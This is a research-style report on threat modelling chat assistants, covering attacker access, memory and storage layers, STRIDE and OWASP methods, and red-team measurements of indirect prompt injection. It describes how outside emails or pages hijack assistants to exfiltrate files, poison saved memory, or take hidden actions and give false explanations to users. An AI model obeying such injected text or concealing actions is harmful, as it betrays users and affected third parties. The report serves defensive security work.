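# Threat Models for Chat-Based Language Model Products: Attacker Access, Sessions and Storage

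## What a threat model of a chat product has to state

In security, threat modelling means studying a description of a system to find out how someone could misuse it. The resulting document, a threat model, states what the system's makers want to protect, from whom, under which assumptions, and what can go wrong. Chat products, the assistants that companies build around large language models, are a fairly recent subject for threat modelling. A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The product around the model also signs users in, stores their conversations, searches their files and sometimes sends messages for them. Much of what a threat model has to state concerns this surrounding product.

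Most threat modelling today uses four questions. *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) has a team ask, in order, what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about those problems, and whether it did a good job.

Adam Shostack, a consultant who earlier led the design of a Microsoft threat modelling tool, developed the wording of the questions between 2006 and 2014 and defends it in detail. "Working on" keeps attention on what a team is changing now, while "building" would bring in the whole system. "What can go wrong?" needs no jargon, though lists such as STRIDE, a mnemonic for common kinds of threat, can help people answer it. The third question allows for fixing the problem, accepting the risk, passing it to someone else or dropping a feature. The last covers whether the work was both effective and efficient. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's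 *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners including Shostack, refers instead to a "good enough" job. Shostack can see how that wording helps beginners, but objects that "good enough" is hard to assess and draws attention away from the long term.

The first question is harder to answer for a chat product than it seems, because the visible interface, a text box and a column of replies, shows little about where text comes from and where it ends up.

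### One message, from input to storage

Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to a mailbox what the landlord wrote about the deposit. The message's route closely follows the minimal model of such products in *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026).

The product may first run the question through an input filter. Its code then assembles the context window, the text the model receives when it produces a reply. This includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, any facts the product has saved about the user, and the new question. The model returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A decoding rule picks a token, and the process repeats until the text is complete. Here the text is a request to search the mailbox. The product's code recognises this as a tool call, runs the search, adds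 the landlord's email to the context window and calls the model again. The second call produces the answer, which may pass through an output filter before the user sees it. The product then adds the exchange to the conversation history, may save a fact for later, and writes a log entry.

So one question has led to two model calls, and in the second call the landlord's words were in the same window as the developer's instructions. This makes possible prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the chat and indirect when it arrives in content the model reads, such as an email, a web page or an image. In *PHANTOM-B*, a list of threats for products that call a language model, Shostack (2026) traces the name to SQL injection, an older attack in which a database treats input as commands. He thinks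 prompt injection is currently unsolvable and the best available defences are probabilistic. His own website has a harmless example of indirect injection, a comment that contains an instruction for any model summarising the page to recommend his training courses.

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, explains the weakness differently. He ranks the sources of instructions from highest to lowest as the developer, the operator (the organisation that deploys the product), the user and the environment, which includes web pages and emails. He argues that most assistants with tools treat text from the environment as though it ranked much higher. This diagnosis sounds more hopeful than Shostack's because a developer could in principle enforce the ranking. However, writing the ranking into the system prompt will not be enough if the model cannot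 reliably separate instructions from data. Ordinary code outside the model then has to enforce it, for instance by withholding a tool. Chu and Shostack agree that the size of the damage depends on what the product allows the model to do.

### Why the model keeps nothing and the product remembers

A model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while people use it. The second call in the example therefore starts with nothing from the first except what the product puts back into the context window. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as independent and stateless. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells developers to send the full conversation every time.

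A provider can keep the text of a conversation even when its model is described as "stateless". Lin uses the word to mean only that the weights stay fixed during use, while the two developer guides use it to mean that each request has to include its own history. OpenAI saves responses for 30 days by default, though the developer can switch this off, and conversation objects on its servers have no 30-day limit. Anthropic offers a trial feature that holds a conversation on its servers, expires it five minutes after the last request and deletes it within an hour of last use. These stores save the developer some work but don't give the model a memory. When a developer continues a stored chain of responses, OpenAI still charges for all the earlier input.

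Because the conversation history is resent with each request, whoever assembles the request controls what history the model receives. Anthropic's guide notes that earlier assistant turns need not have come from the model, and developers can insert replies it never gave. This is a legitimate technique, but an attacker who can alter stored history can also change what the model receives as its own earlier words, and the model has no separate copy to check them against.

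Lin distinguishes three kinds of memory by where the information is held. Parametric memory is what training left in the model's weights. Contextual memory is what is currently in the context window. External memory consists of logs, user profiles, documents and indices that the product keeps outside the model and selectively feeds back into it, and many of the privacy and governance risks are concentrated there. Lin criticises a publisher's policy for treating several stores as one when it warns authors that the organisation running a generative AI will probably have access to what they enter. It would be more useful to establish where the text is stored, who can access each store, and how long the text stays there.

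Chu instead classifies memory by how long it lasts. In-context memory lasts for a session, meaning one conversation with its own context. The product actually rebuilds the context window at each call, but resending the history makes it seem continuous. An external short-term store also lasts for a session and then clears. Long-term memory persists indefinitely, and Chu considers it the most critical for security. Procedural memory, stored in fine-tuned weights or prompt templates, persists longest and is the hardest to audit.

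Chu also classifies attacks by when the harm follows. It may come within the same model call, later in the same session, in another session, or, when the cause lies in the weights or in slow drift, at no predictable time. An attack that crosses sessions is hard to detect because planting the text looks like a normal write, using it looks like a normal read, and no single session contains both. Research has concentrated on other kinds of attack. Chu assigned 144 classifications to 116 papers by layer and timing, of which 63 concerned effects within one call and 21 concerned effects across sessions. The gap is wide, though the exact counts deserve some caution because he did the sorting alone.

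The table lists the storage layers, the places where a chat product keeps text. The entries describe common designs, and individual products differ from them.

| Storage layer | Who writes it | Who reads it | How long it lasts | Can the user inspect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The product's code, from the system prompt, messages, saved memory, search results and tool output | The model | One call | In part; the user sees the messages but seldom everything the product added |
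| Conversation history | The user and the model, turn by turn | The user; the product's code when it resends the history; sometimes a search tool | Until the user deletes it or a retention rule removes it | Yes |
| Saved memory | The user, through settings or a request in chat; often the model, without a request | The model, in later sessions | Until someone deletes it, which may be long after the original chat has gone | Usually, but sometimes only as a summary |
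| Retrieval index (a searchable store of passages) | Indexing software, and indirectly whoever wrote the documents | Search code, which passes matching passages to the model | Until the source goes and the index updates | The documents usually, the index seldom |
| Cache | Server software, or an app on the user's device | The same software | Minutes or hours on many servers; possibly longer on a device | Seldom |
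| Log | The product's and the provider's software | Staff, safety systems, and in some products customer administrators | For the retention period, often 30 days or more | Seldom |

Saved memory shows why the details of a product can matter to its threat model. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as a mailbox. The summary that users see may leave things out. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

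Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two versions of the memory feature. In the older version, deleting a conversation also removed its content from memory, but in the newer one the memory entries remain until the user deletes them separately. The newer version lists all its entries under topics that the user can read and edit. An organisation's audit log does not record members' edits to memory, so an investigator could not use it to find out when someone changed an entry.

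Private modes complicate the threat model further because a session may be able to read memories without creating them. OpenAI says a temporary chat creates no memories but can use existing ones if the user chose a personalised chat at the start. An attacker therefore could not plant a lasting memory through such a session but might still extract an existing one. Private conversations may also be stored after they end. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* gives a default retention period of 30 days for incognito conversations, even though they appear in neither the user's history nor memory.

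### Grades of attacker access

Attacker access is what an attacker can read, write or observe before the attack begins. Six grades of access cover most cases that matter for a chat product.

- An outside author has no account. This attacker controls an email, web page or document that the assistant will read, and sees nothing in return unless the assistant sends something out.
- An ordinary user has a normal account with no special privileges, and can type, upload files, save memories and study the replies.
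- The holder of a stolen account can do whatever the victim can do after signing in, which usually includes reading old conversations and changing settings.
- A local process is software on the victim's own machine, such as a malicious browser extension. Its reach depends on its permissions and may extend to prompts, replies and files on disk.
- A network observer sits between the user and the service. If encryption works, this attacker can see the timing and volume of traffic but cannot read or change the text.
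- An operator insider works for the organisation that runs the product, or has obtained an employee's permissions, and may be able to read logs or write to databases directly.

These grades have no single order. A network observer on an encrypted connection has a more privileged position than a stranger with an email address, but far less influence over what the model reads. Chu likewise declines to put his own classes of actor in a single order. He also includes the supply-chain attacker, who tampers with a model or software package before the product's makers install it. A threat model of a finished product can leave out that attacker if it states the assumption that the components are sound.

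Access is also different from knowledge. An attack is white-box if the attacker knows the internals of a given part of the product, and black-box otherwise. A threat model that uses these terms has to name the part, because an attacker may know the system prompt word for word but know nothing about the weights.

Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, built attacks at two of these grades. Their attacker tries to make a programmer's assistant produce insecure code, either by changing the standing instructions in a stolen account or by using a malicious browser extension. They exclude insiders and people who intercept encrypted traffic, because those attacks require much greater capability. To argue that a stolen account is realistic, they cite the security firm Cisco Talos, which found that attackers used valid accounts in 26% of its incident-response cases in 2023.

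When the team examined the product in June 2025, anyone with access to an account could change its standing instructions, even from another continent, without triggering a notice. The text appeared only in the settings. Seven of the eight participants who received code from the altered account did not notice the flaws in it. Eight people are too few for a reliable rate, though they had experience in programming and security. The settings page accepted the attacker's instructions as the user's own, so the attacker did not have to get them past any safeguard.

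The grade can completely change a sentence's meaning. An example is the claim that "the attacker can poison memory" when the poisoned entry records the wrong bank account for a supplier.

An outside author can poison the assistant's memory only if the assistant reads the attacker's email, text from an email can lead to a memory entry, and nobody catches the entry before a later session uses it. The fault then lies in how the product treats what it reads. An ordinary user can save the same entry without any trick, but only in their own memory, where it harms nobody else unless the product shares memory between accounts or lets one user write to another's. The holder of a stolen account writes the entry as the victim, so better resistance to prompt injection would not help. A local process might change the user's request before it leaves the browser. A network observer cannot plant the entry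 while encryption holds. An operator insider might edit the database and reach thousands of accounts at once. The repairs range from checking memory writes to stricter rules for staff, and a reader who knows only that memory "can be poisoned" cannot choose between them.

### Capability, environment and storage

Ryu and colleagues list their attacker's capabilities separately from their other assumptions, a practice worth copying. A capability assumption describes what the attacker can do, while an environment assumption is something the threat model takes as true about the surrounding system, such as working authentication. Their environment assumptions include a provider that is honest but may have left gaps in its protection, and a victim who accepts generated code with little review. The result depends on this assumption about the victim's habits as much as on anything technical.

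A threat model of a chat product also has to state which storage layers exist, who can write to them, when the model receives their contents, and how long the contents last. Papers often leave these assumptions implicit, perhaps because a storage design looks like a fact about the product. A claim that deleting a conversation also removes what the assistant remembered from it would be true of one version of Anthropic's memory and false of the other, which suggests that a threat model should describe the storage design and date the description.

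One way to test a threat model is to deny its assumptions one at a time. Suppose the finding is that a stranger's email can change how an assistant behaves next week. The capability assumption is that the stranger can send mail to a mailbox the assistant reads. If the mailbox accepts only colleagues' messages, the attacker must first take over a colleague's account. The storage assumption is that something from the email can be saved in storage that later sessions use. If nothing is saved there, the effect ends with the session, even if the model obeyed the email. The environment assumption is that sign-in works. If it does not, the attack may still succeed, but the attacker has simpler options and the finding overstates the importance of memory.

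### Why authors leave the vendor out

A vendor-agnostic threat model describes its findings in terms of design features that many products share. For example, it refers to "an assistant that can save memories while reading email" without naming the brand or version. The main advantage is that the findings last longer. A provider may patch a specific flaw within days, but a finding about the feature still applies to the next product that has it. PHANTOM-B takes this approach. Shostack intends its eight kinds of threat to apply to any system that calls a language model, whether the model runs on the caller's own hardware or at a provider, and he omits defences partly because they change faster than the threats.

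Describing products by feature also lets buyers compare them on equal terms, and it avoids singling out a provider because a tester happened to choose it. Ryu and colleagues tested ChatGPT because so many developers use it, which is a sensible reason but not evidence about whether its rivals are safer. Outsiders sometimes have little choice but to describe a product by its features. In a paper on power and threat modelling, Shostack points out that researchers and consumers comparing products don't have the same access to information as a system's creators. They can often tell that a product has saved memory but can't see the code that decides what goes into it.

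The approach has drawbacks. A label such as "saved memory" covers designs that behave in opposite ways, so a general finding must still specify the exact feature it depends on, along with the product and date of the test behind it. Shostack also worries that the wider the view of a system, the smaller the share of findings anyone can act on, and he would have each team concentrate on the part it is working on. That is good advice for a team with a release to ship, but it fits stored text less well, because the people who build email reading and the people who build memory may each find nothing wrong with their own part. The Threat Modeling Manifesto recommends making several representations of a system, since no single one is ideal. By that reasoning, a team can use a general model alongside its own detailed diagram.

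### An example assistant

This report tries out findings from different products on one fictional assistant with a fixed design. People use the assistant through individual accounts, and it has four features.

The product keeps a conversation history, which the user can reopen, continue or delete. It also has saved memory, which consists of short notes about the user that the model writes with or without a request. The product adds these notes to the context window in later sessions, and the user can read and delete them in the settings. For document search, the user uploads files, and the product divides them into passages in a retrieval index and adds relevant passages to the context window when they are needed for a question. The user can also connect a mailbox, which lets the assistant read incoming email and send messages from the user's address.

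All four features are available in the same session. A user might ask for a reply to a supplier's email that uses figures from an uploaded contract, the tone recorded in saved memory and a point from earlier in the conversation. The description doesn't specify safeguards, such as a confirmation before a message is sent, because the choice of safeguards depends on how the product's risks rank.

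## A general model drawn from a data-flow diagram

One way to find the risks in a chat assistant is to draw a data-flow diagram, which shows the people, programs and data stores in the system, with arrows for the data that moves between them. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, where the receiving side should check data before relying on it.

In June 2023, security consultant Gavin Klondike, writing as GTKlondike, drew a data-flow diagram in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications* for a hypothetical product that could use any large language model. AI Village, a community of security researchers, advised him, and he discussed the work in *Threat modeling for large language model applications*, an episode of The Threat Modeling Podcast. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, had just begun its first list for language models, and participants disagreed about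 which problems were vulnerabilities and which were simply how the models operate. Klondike hoped that a diagram with stated assumptions would help settle the question.

### Four elements and three boundaries

The diagram has four elements: the model, external prompt sources (such as users, emails and websites), server-side functions (the code that acts on the model's requests) and private data sources (such as internal documents and databases). The model is in the middle, and a trust boundary separates it from each of the other elements. In the fictional assistant, the user and the senders of incoming email are outside the product, the code that sends email is a server-side function, and uploaded files and saved memory are private data.

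Developers of ordinary web applications worry mainly about incoming data. GTKlondike treats data crossing the outer boundary in either direction as a risk, because anyone who influences the model's input can also influence its output. His example is a reply containing a script that then runs in the user's browser.

Data can leave by the same route. ByteByteGo's *LLM Security Basics* describes a June 2025 demonstration in which Aim Security researchers used one email to make Microsoft 365 Copilot fetch a company's internal files and send them to an external server, without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw within days and reported that no customers were affected. A check on outgoing data could have stopped the transfer however the attacker had worded the email's hidden instructions, while a check on incoming mail would have had to recognise them.

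GTKlondike looks for specific threats by applying STRIDE to each boundary. The six letters stand for spoofing (using someone else's credentials), tampering (maliciously changing data), repudiation (acting in a way that nobody can trace to the culprit), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each element at a boundary, he notes the strengths and weaknesses in each of these categories. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025) also uses a data-flow diagram and STRIDE, applying them to a medical product.

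The exercise yields a list of seven vulnerabilities, four of them at the outer boundary. Users can override the system prompt (prompt injection) and may be able to change settings such as the choice of model. They may also type in secrets, and the model cannot reliably keep sensitive information out of its replies. At the boundary with server-side functions, the model's output may cause unintended code to run, and the functions may return sensitive information to the model. At the boundary with private data, the model may give users documents they have no right to see.

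### Why authorisation sits outside the model

The model is poorly suited to deciding who may see what. Any text in the context window can influence the reply, and an instruction to keep part of it secret is only more text. GTKlondike puts it strongly: "Anything presented to an LLM can be retrieved by a user." The product therefore has to check permissions before it adds a document to the context window. He recommends that each data store treat a request from the model like one from a typical user.

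*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), written for the security firm NCC Group, treats the model itself as a potential attacker. In one scenario, a model compares financial records and can read those of several users at once. The ordinary interface shows each user only their own records, but a user who can steer the model may obtain or change someone else's. The other scenarios involve manipulated answers to other users, poisoned training data, and theft or misuse of anything the model can access, such as a password in its system prompt.

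He has little confidence in controls that rely on the model's behaviour. A developer can hide a marker in the system prompt to detect leaks, or have a second model watch the first, but he argues that such controls often raise false alarms and determined attackers can get around them. He would instead limit the model to what the current user is allowed to do.

That limit works well against an ordinary user who wants another person's data, but much less well against an outside author. The fictional assistant has to read the user's mail and send messages from the user's address, so a stranger whose email takes control of the assistant can do both, and every check on the user's identity would still pass.

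nccdavid has a separate proposal for untrusted text. One model takes the user's requests and can act on them, while another summarises material such as product reviews and has no access to confidential data or to functions that change anything. The acting model leaves a placeholder in its reply, and ordinary code fills in the summary afterwards, so the acting model never receives the reviewer's words. A malicious review could still mislead the person reading the summary, but it could not trigger an action.

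The arrangement works better for summaries than for correspondence. To draft a reply that answers a supplier's questions, a model needs access to those questions. nccdavid accepts that the design does not solve the problem in every case.

### The assumptions three years on

GTKlondike lists eight assumptions, so readers can test his threat model against a 2026 product. The first is that the product uses a private or fine-tuned model. The fictional assistant doesn't need one, because it gets facts about the user from files, email and memory. His advice not to train a model on confidential data therefore matters less here than the choice of what goes into the context window.

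He also assumes that the surrounding application follows OWASP's standard advice, so he leaves out conventional flaws. This is a sensible way to limit the exercise, but it isn't evidence that the flaws are absent. Shostack includes "missing security engineering" among the eight threats in PHANTOM-B because adding a language model can magnify ordinary faults, especially when a team is in a hurry to ship.

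The threat model assumes that the product authenticates users before they reach the language model, but has no authorisation checks between the language model and other components, and no content filters between the language model and its functions or data. Authentication does not keep out an attacker with a stolen account, a case Ryu and colleagues consider realistic. Assuming no internal checks or filters gives a useful worst case even for a product that has them, since a filter that usually works can still fail.

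GTKlondike treats unrestricted access to the model's API, the interface through which other programs call it, as a threat. Whether this still applies depends on the product, because providers now sell such access as a normal service. Users of the fictional assistant have only their own accounts, so an attacker would need a stolen key or another fault to reach the model directly.

The decision to ignore denial of service is harder to defend now. Unbounded consumption ranks sixth in OWASP's 2026 list of risks for language model applications, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. An attacker who triggers many model calls may run up a large bill for the service's owner without taking the service down. The severity label for this kind of waste depends on the scoring method. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 works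 on attacks and defences, gives it 6.9 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a medium score, but rates it critical under OWASP's own method.

GTKlondike also assumes that the product stores conversations for debugging and for improving future models. He treats storage as a privacy risk, in which text reaches people who should not read it. This assumption is still realistic but now incomplete, because chat products also feed stored text back to the model.

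The last assumption, that prompts from server-side functions come only from internal channels, is weak because stored text can come from outside the product. GTKlondike counts the text of a fetched email or web page as external input, which crosses the outer boundary. That works while the text stays in the session where it arrived. But suppose the assistant reads an email about a supplier's new bank account and saves a note of the details in a private data store. In a later session, the product's code retrieves the note and adds it to the context window. On the diagram, the note is internal data, even though its content came from a stranger. A contract in the retrieval index raises the same problem if the user uploaded it but the other party wrote it.

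GTKlondike warns about server output that goes back into the model, but the filtering he recommends removes sensitive information before it reaches a user or becomes training data. It would leave a false bank account number in place. nccdavid comes closer with "persistent world corruption", in which a model uses data that is not isolated to one user's session. In his example, an attacker's post in a forum thread affects the summary that other users receive. A poisoned note also fits his definition, although it comes back to the same user later.

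A better diagram would classify text by who wrote it as well as where the product keeps it. The note about the bank account would then be trusted no more than the email it came from, and reading the note in a later session would count as crossing the outer boundary again.

### What the newer methods make an analyst write down

The threats in PHANTOM-B, which dates from July 2026, are prompt injection, missing security engineering, hallucination, treating the model as human, answers that nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance and bias. GTKlondike discusses hallucination, training-data poisoning and bias but leaves them off his own list. He omits hallucination because models normally work by predicting likely text, whether or not it is true, and he would have security teams plan around it. He omits poisoning and bias because his diagram begins with a finished model, and for poisoning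 he also wanted a recent case from outside academic research. Shostack cites research in which roughly 250 documents were enough to poison models across a wide range of sizes. An experiment does not meet GTKlondike's condition, but the small number is a reason for concern when developers gather training text from the open web.

OWASP has two relevant lists. The 2026 Top 10 for language model applications starts with prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, which means that a model has more power to act than it should. The other seven, in order, are supply-chain risks, poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in retrieval stores and improper output handling. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that hidden context exposure replaced the narrower "system prompt leakage". The new category covers any hidden text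 that an attacker can read back, which could include saved memories. A separate list for agents, systems that act with some independence, came out in December 2025 and covers risks such as goal hijacking.

MITRE ATLAS catalogues the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes AI 100-2, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning organised partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Moia and colleagues find both helpful for standard terminology but limited in covering attacks on whole systems built around a language model.

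The table compares how far each method prompts an analyst to state the three kinds of information that findings about a chat product often depend on.

| Method | Attacker access | Session behaviour | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTKlondike's model | Partly; users and senders of email share one element | Implicit | Partly; includes private data and stored conversations |
| PHANTOM-B | Implicit | Partly; mentions injections spread over several messages | Mostly implicit; one question covers what data the model can access |
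| OWASP's 2026 list | Left to the attack scenarios in the guide | Implicit in the categories | Partly; has categories for hidden context and retrieval stores |
| MITRE ATLAS | Depends on the technique | Depends on the technique | Depends on the technique |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Explicit, as capabilities and knowledge | Implicit | Implicit |
| Moia and colleagues | Partly; gives the attacker's knowledge and form of interaction | Partly; separates single from repeated interactions | Partly; includes databases but not saved memory |

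None of these methods requires all three details, though an analyst can add the missing ones. For instance, a team could finish a PHANTOM-B review without recording whether memory carries over between sessions.

Shostack published his own comparison of the tools, which concerns convenience and coverage.

| Tool | Best suited to | Effort to learn | Effort to use | Threat uniqueness | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
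| PHANTOM-B | Users of language models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| OWASP Top 10 for language models | Developers | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| AI Exchange | Data scientists | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
| Google's SAIF | Language model engineers | Medium | Low | High | High |
| MITRE ATLAS | Users of language models | High | High | Medium | High |
| BIML's risk analysis for language models | Those who train models | High | High | High | High |
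| MAESTRO | Not evaluated | Very high | High | Not evaluated | Not evaluated |

"Threat uniqueness" seems to mean how little a tool repeats from older lists. Shostack marks OWASP down because sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage both fall under information disclosure in STRIDE. The ratings are one expert's judgement, and his own tool is among those compared. They predate the August 2026 edition of OWASP's list, which kept the overlap under a broader name.

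PHANTOM-B includes no mitigations. Shostack explains that they change rapidly and that other publications already cover them well, and he notes that Google made the same choice for SAIF. Leaving them out keeps the tool short, but a team will need another source to decide what to do about its findings.

### Finding threats and ranking them

A team cannot tell from a list of threats which ones matter most unless the list includes each attacker's access. For example, "prompt injection" covers both a user who persuades the assistant to break its rules and a stranger whose email makes the assistant forward the user's correspondence. The user might harm nobody else, while the stranger needs no account and harms someone who did nothing wrong. A team that sees only the heading "prompt injection" has no reason to address the email attack first.

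Shostack partly addresses this by intending the eight threats as "prompts, rather than categories". A team starts with a general threat and looks for specific ways it could arise in its own product, and a threat it finds still counts if it fits none of the eight. PHANTOM-B also applies only to the parts of a system around the language model, and he recommends STRIDE for the system as a whole. Together the two should miss less than either alone. But STRIDE also doesn't rank the threats it produces, so the team still has to record who could carry out each one and under what conditions.

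OWASP does rank its risks, but for the industry as a whole. For the 2026 edition it analysed real incidents for the first time, 7,714 of them according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The list was still based on a community vote, which sometimes differed from the incident data. OWASP (2026) presents the result as a guide to the most critical risks in LLM applications, but the order may be wrong for a particular product. Improper output handling is now last, for example, but it may matter more for the fictional assistant, whose output can be an email to a real person.

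### How the deployment changes the threats

Moia and colleagues tie threats to particular designs. They describe each scenario with a string of codes for the stage of development, the type of use and seven design choices: the source of the training data, where the system runs, its software libraries, whether users share infrastructure, how prompts arrive, which outside resources the model can use, and how it learns from use. They then apply STRIDE to four scenarios and score the threats.

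Impersonation of a user scores 6.4 in a hosted application and 5.0 in a chatbot that runs on the user's own device. Moia and colleagues attribute the drop to the need for physical access to the device, although they also allow for an attacker who gets the user to install malware. Running the model locally brings other threats, such as reverse engineering. The hosted application can also use tools and the internet, while the local chatbot cannot, so the 1.4-point gap is only a rough guide to the effect of hosting.

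Access to tools changes which threats appear. In the agent scenario, a malicious email can lead to code running on the system, a threat scored at 7.1. The local chatbot has no such entry because it cannot fetch content or run commands. An outsider can still reach it if a user copies text from a web page without noticing the instructions hidden in it and pastes that text into the chat.

The fictional assistant would be hard to place in this scheme. Moia and colleagues define a chatbot as a system in which the user fully controls what the model receives, so an assistant with a connected mailbox counts as an agent. They mention that agents usually have memory, but the scheme's string has no code for it. The field for continuous learning covers user feedback and federated learning (training on data that stays with its owners), which change the model rather than store notes about a user. Two assistants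 could therefore have the same string even if only one kept memories between sessions.

*A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications* (Tao, Cheng et al., 2025) covers OpenAI's custom GPTs, assistants that outside developers configure with their own instructions, files and connections to other services. It sorts threats by whether the assistant, its user or both are malicious, and combines these three cases with five channels through which data can move: conversation, files, the network, commands that run code, and sign-in to other services. A malicious assistant can exploit all five. When both sides are malicious, the main concern is that they use the platform to share harmful material through conversation and files.

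The team used STRIDE to identify 26 possible attacks and confirmed 19 of them at least in part on the real platform. They held back on testing others to avoid affecting the live service, so the seven unconfirmed attacks do not show that the platform's defences worked.

The platform did not clearly separate developers' data from users' data. If an assistant could run code, a user could list and download its developer's uploaded files. Tao and colleagues recovered files and system prompts from public assistants this way. A malicious assistant could also copy personal details from a user's tax form while showing the user only the corrected text. The platform told users that custom assistants could not view their chats. The researchers recommend keeping developers' and users' data apart and letting users decide which actions an assistant may take for them in other services.

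Their evidence on repudiation is weaker. They infer that the platform may have poor logging because the same user saw a different machine identifier in each of two sessions. But separate sessions could well run on separate virtual machines, and the provider could still keep records elsewhere that link the sessions to an account.

Sorting attacks by role shows each attacker's access much more clearly than a general list does, but the roles come from one platform. Tao and colleagues consider only two parties, the custom assistant and its user, and attribute any deceptive website to one of them. The fictional assistant has no third-party developers, but anyone who knows the user's address can put text in the connected mailbox, so its threat model would need a separate role for the outside author.

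## Red-team tests in which outsiders control what the assistant reads

Red-team tests, in which people attack a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses, can estimate how often an outsider's email or web page hijacks an assistant. Testers usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test cases, in which the attacker achieves their goal. The rate depends on the model and on what the testers let the attacker know, how many tries they allow and what they count as success.

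### A competition with a two-part goal

The security company Gray Swan ran a three-week public competition in indirect prompt injection with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several AI companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

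The organisers wrote 41 scenarios and left four pilot scenarios out of the final rates. Eighteen of the 41 involved assistants with tools such as a mailbox or a shop, 15 involved coding assistants, and eight involved assistants that operate a computer through screenshots. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the mailbox. The attacker wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The fictional assistant could face almost the same attack if it had permission to change a message's status.

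A successful attack normally had to cause the harmful action and hide it from the user. A program checked whether the assistant had taken the action, and a language model then scored the visible reply on up to three criteria. These always included giving no sign of the manipulation and sometimes included giving a false explanation. Seven scenarios used only the program, and two used only the language model.

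Hiding the action matters because a user who receives an ordinary summary has no reason to look further. Many products show a record of the assistant's actions, but Dziemian and colleagues think these records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

The second condition, that the model hide the harmful action, also lowers the success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough in about 53% of those cases, which gives the reported 8.5%. Opus 4.5 hid it well enough in only about 24% of the cases where it took the action, so its rate for the action alone would be roughly 2% instead of 0.5%. For the fictional assistant, the rate for the action alone is more relevant to outgoing email, because a user who learns from the reply that the assistant has just sent a contract to a stranger can't get the contract back.

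### What transfer between models implies

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a model whose weights anyone can download, never worked on Opus 4.5. Forty-four attacks are a small sample, but across the other models, too, attacks tended to transfer from robust models to weaker ones but not the reverse. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also notes this pattern.

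Some attacks worked across many scenarios and models with few changes. One template, which presents the situation as a simulation with a control panel, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single participant contributed all 63 versions.

These results suggest that an assistant is exposed to this attack if it reads outsiders' text and can act on it, whichever company made the model. No single rate describes every company's model, since the highest rate was 17 times the lowest. The results also suggest that an attacker doesn't need to know which model a product uses, because an attack that works on the most robust model available has a good chance of working on others.

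Transfer also limits what a deployer can learn from published attacks. For safety reasons, the organisers published only 95 of the attacks on Qwen, all of which had failed against every closed model tested. Testing one of those closed models with this public set should give a success rate near zero, which would be weak evidence that the model can resist a new attack.

### How new attacks changed an earlier result

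CAISI had already shown how quickly a low rate can become out of date. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 when CAISI was still called the US AI Safety Institute, reports tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024. The tests used AgentDojo, a framework from researchers at ETH Zurich that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging product Slack and a bank.

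The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time in the workspace. Staff then developed new attacks with red-teamers from the UK institute, using some of the workspace's user tasks and holding out others for testing. On the held-out tasks, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so they were not simply fitted to the workspace.

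The model was the same in both tests, and only the attacks changed. The figures no longer describe Claude, but the method still matters. The 11% figure came from testing the model's resistance to attacks that already existed when Anthropic released it, and the 81% figure came from testing it against an adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence.

### One model with many success rates

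Later tests of Opus 4.5 show how much the rate for one model can vary. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from another Gray Swan benchmark, and Anthropic published figures for its own browser extension.

| Test of Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Successes among all attempts | 0.5% |
| Competition | Scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% |
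| Rerun after the competition | Successes among attacks that had broken some model | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Success with one very strong attack | 4.7% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | At least one success in 100 attempts | 63% |
| Anthropic's browser test, model only | Successes among an adaptive attacker's attempts | 8.0% |
| Anthropic's browser test, with improved safeguards | Successes among an adaptive attacker's attempts | 1.4% |

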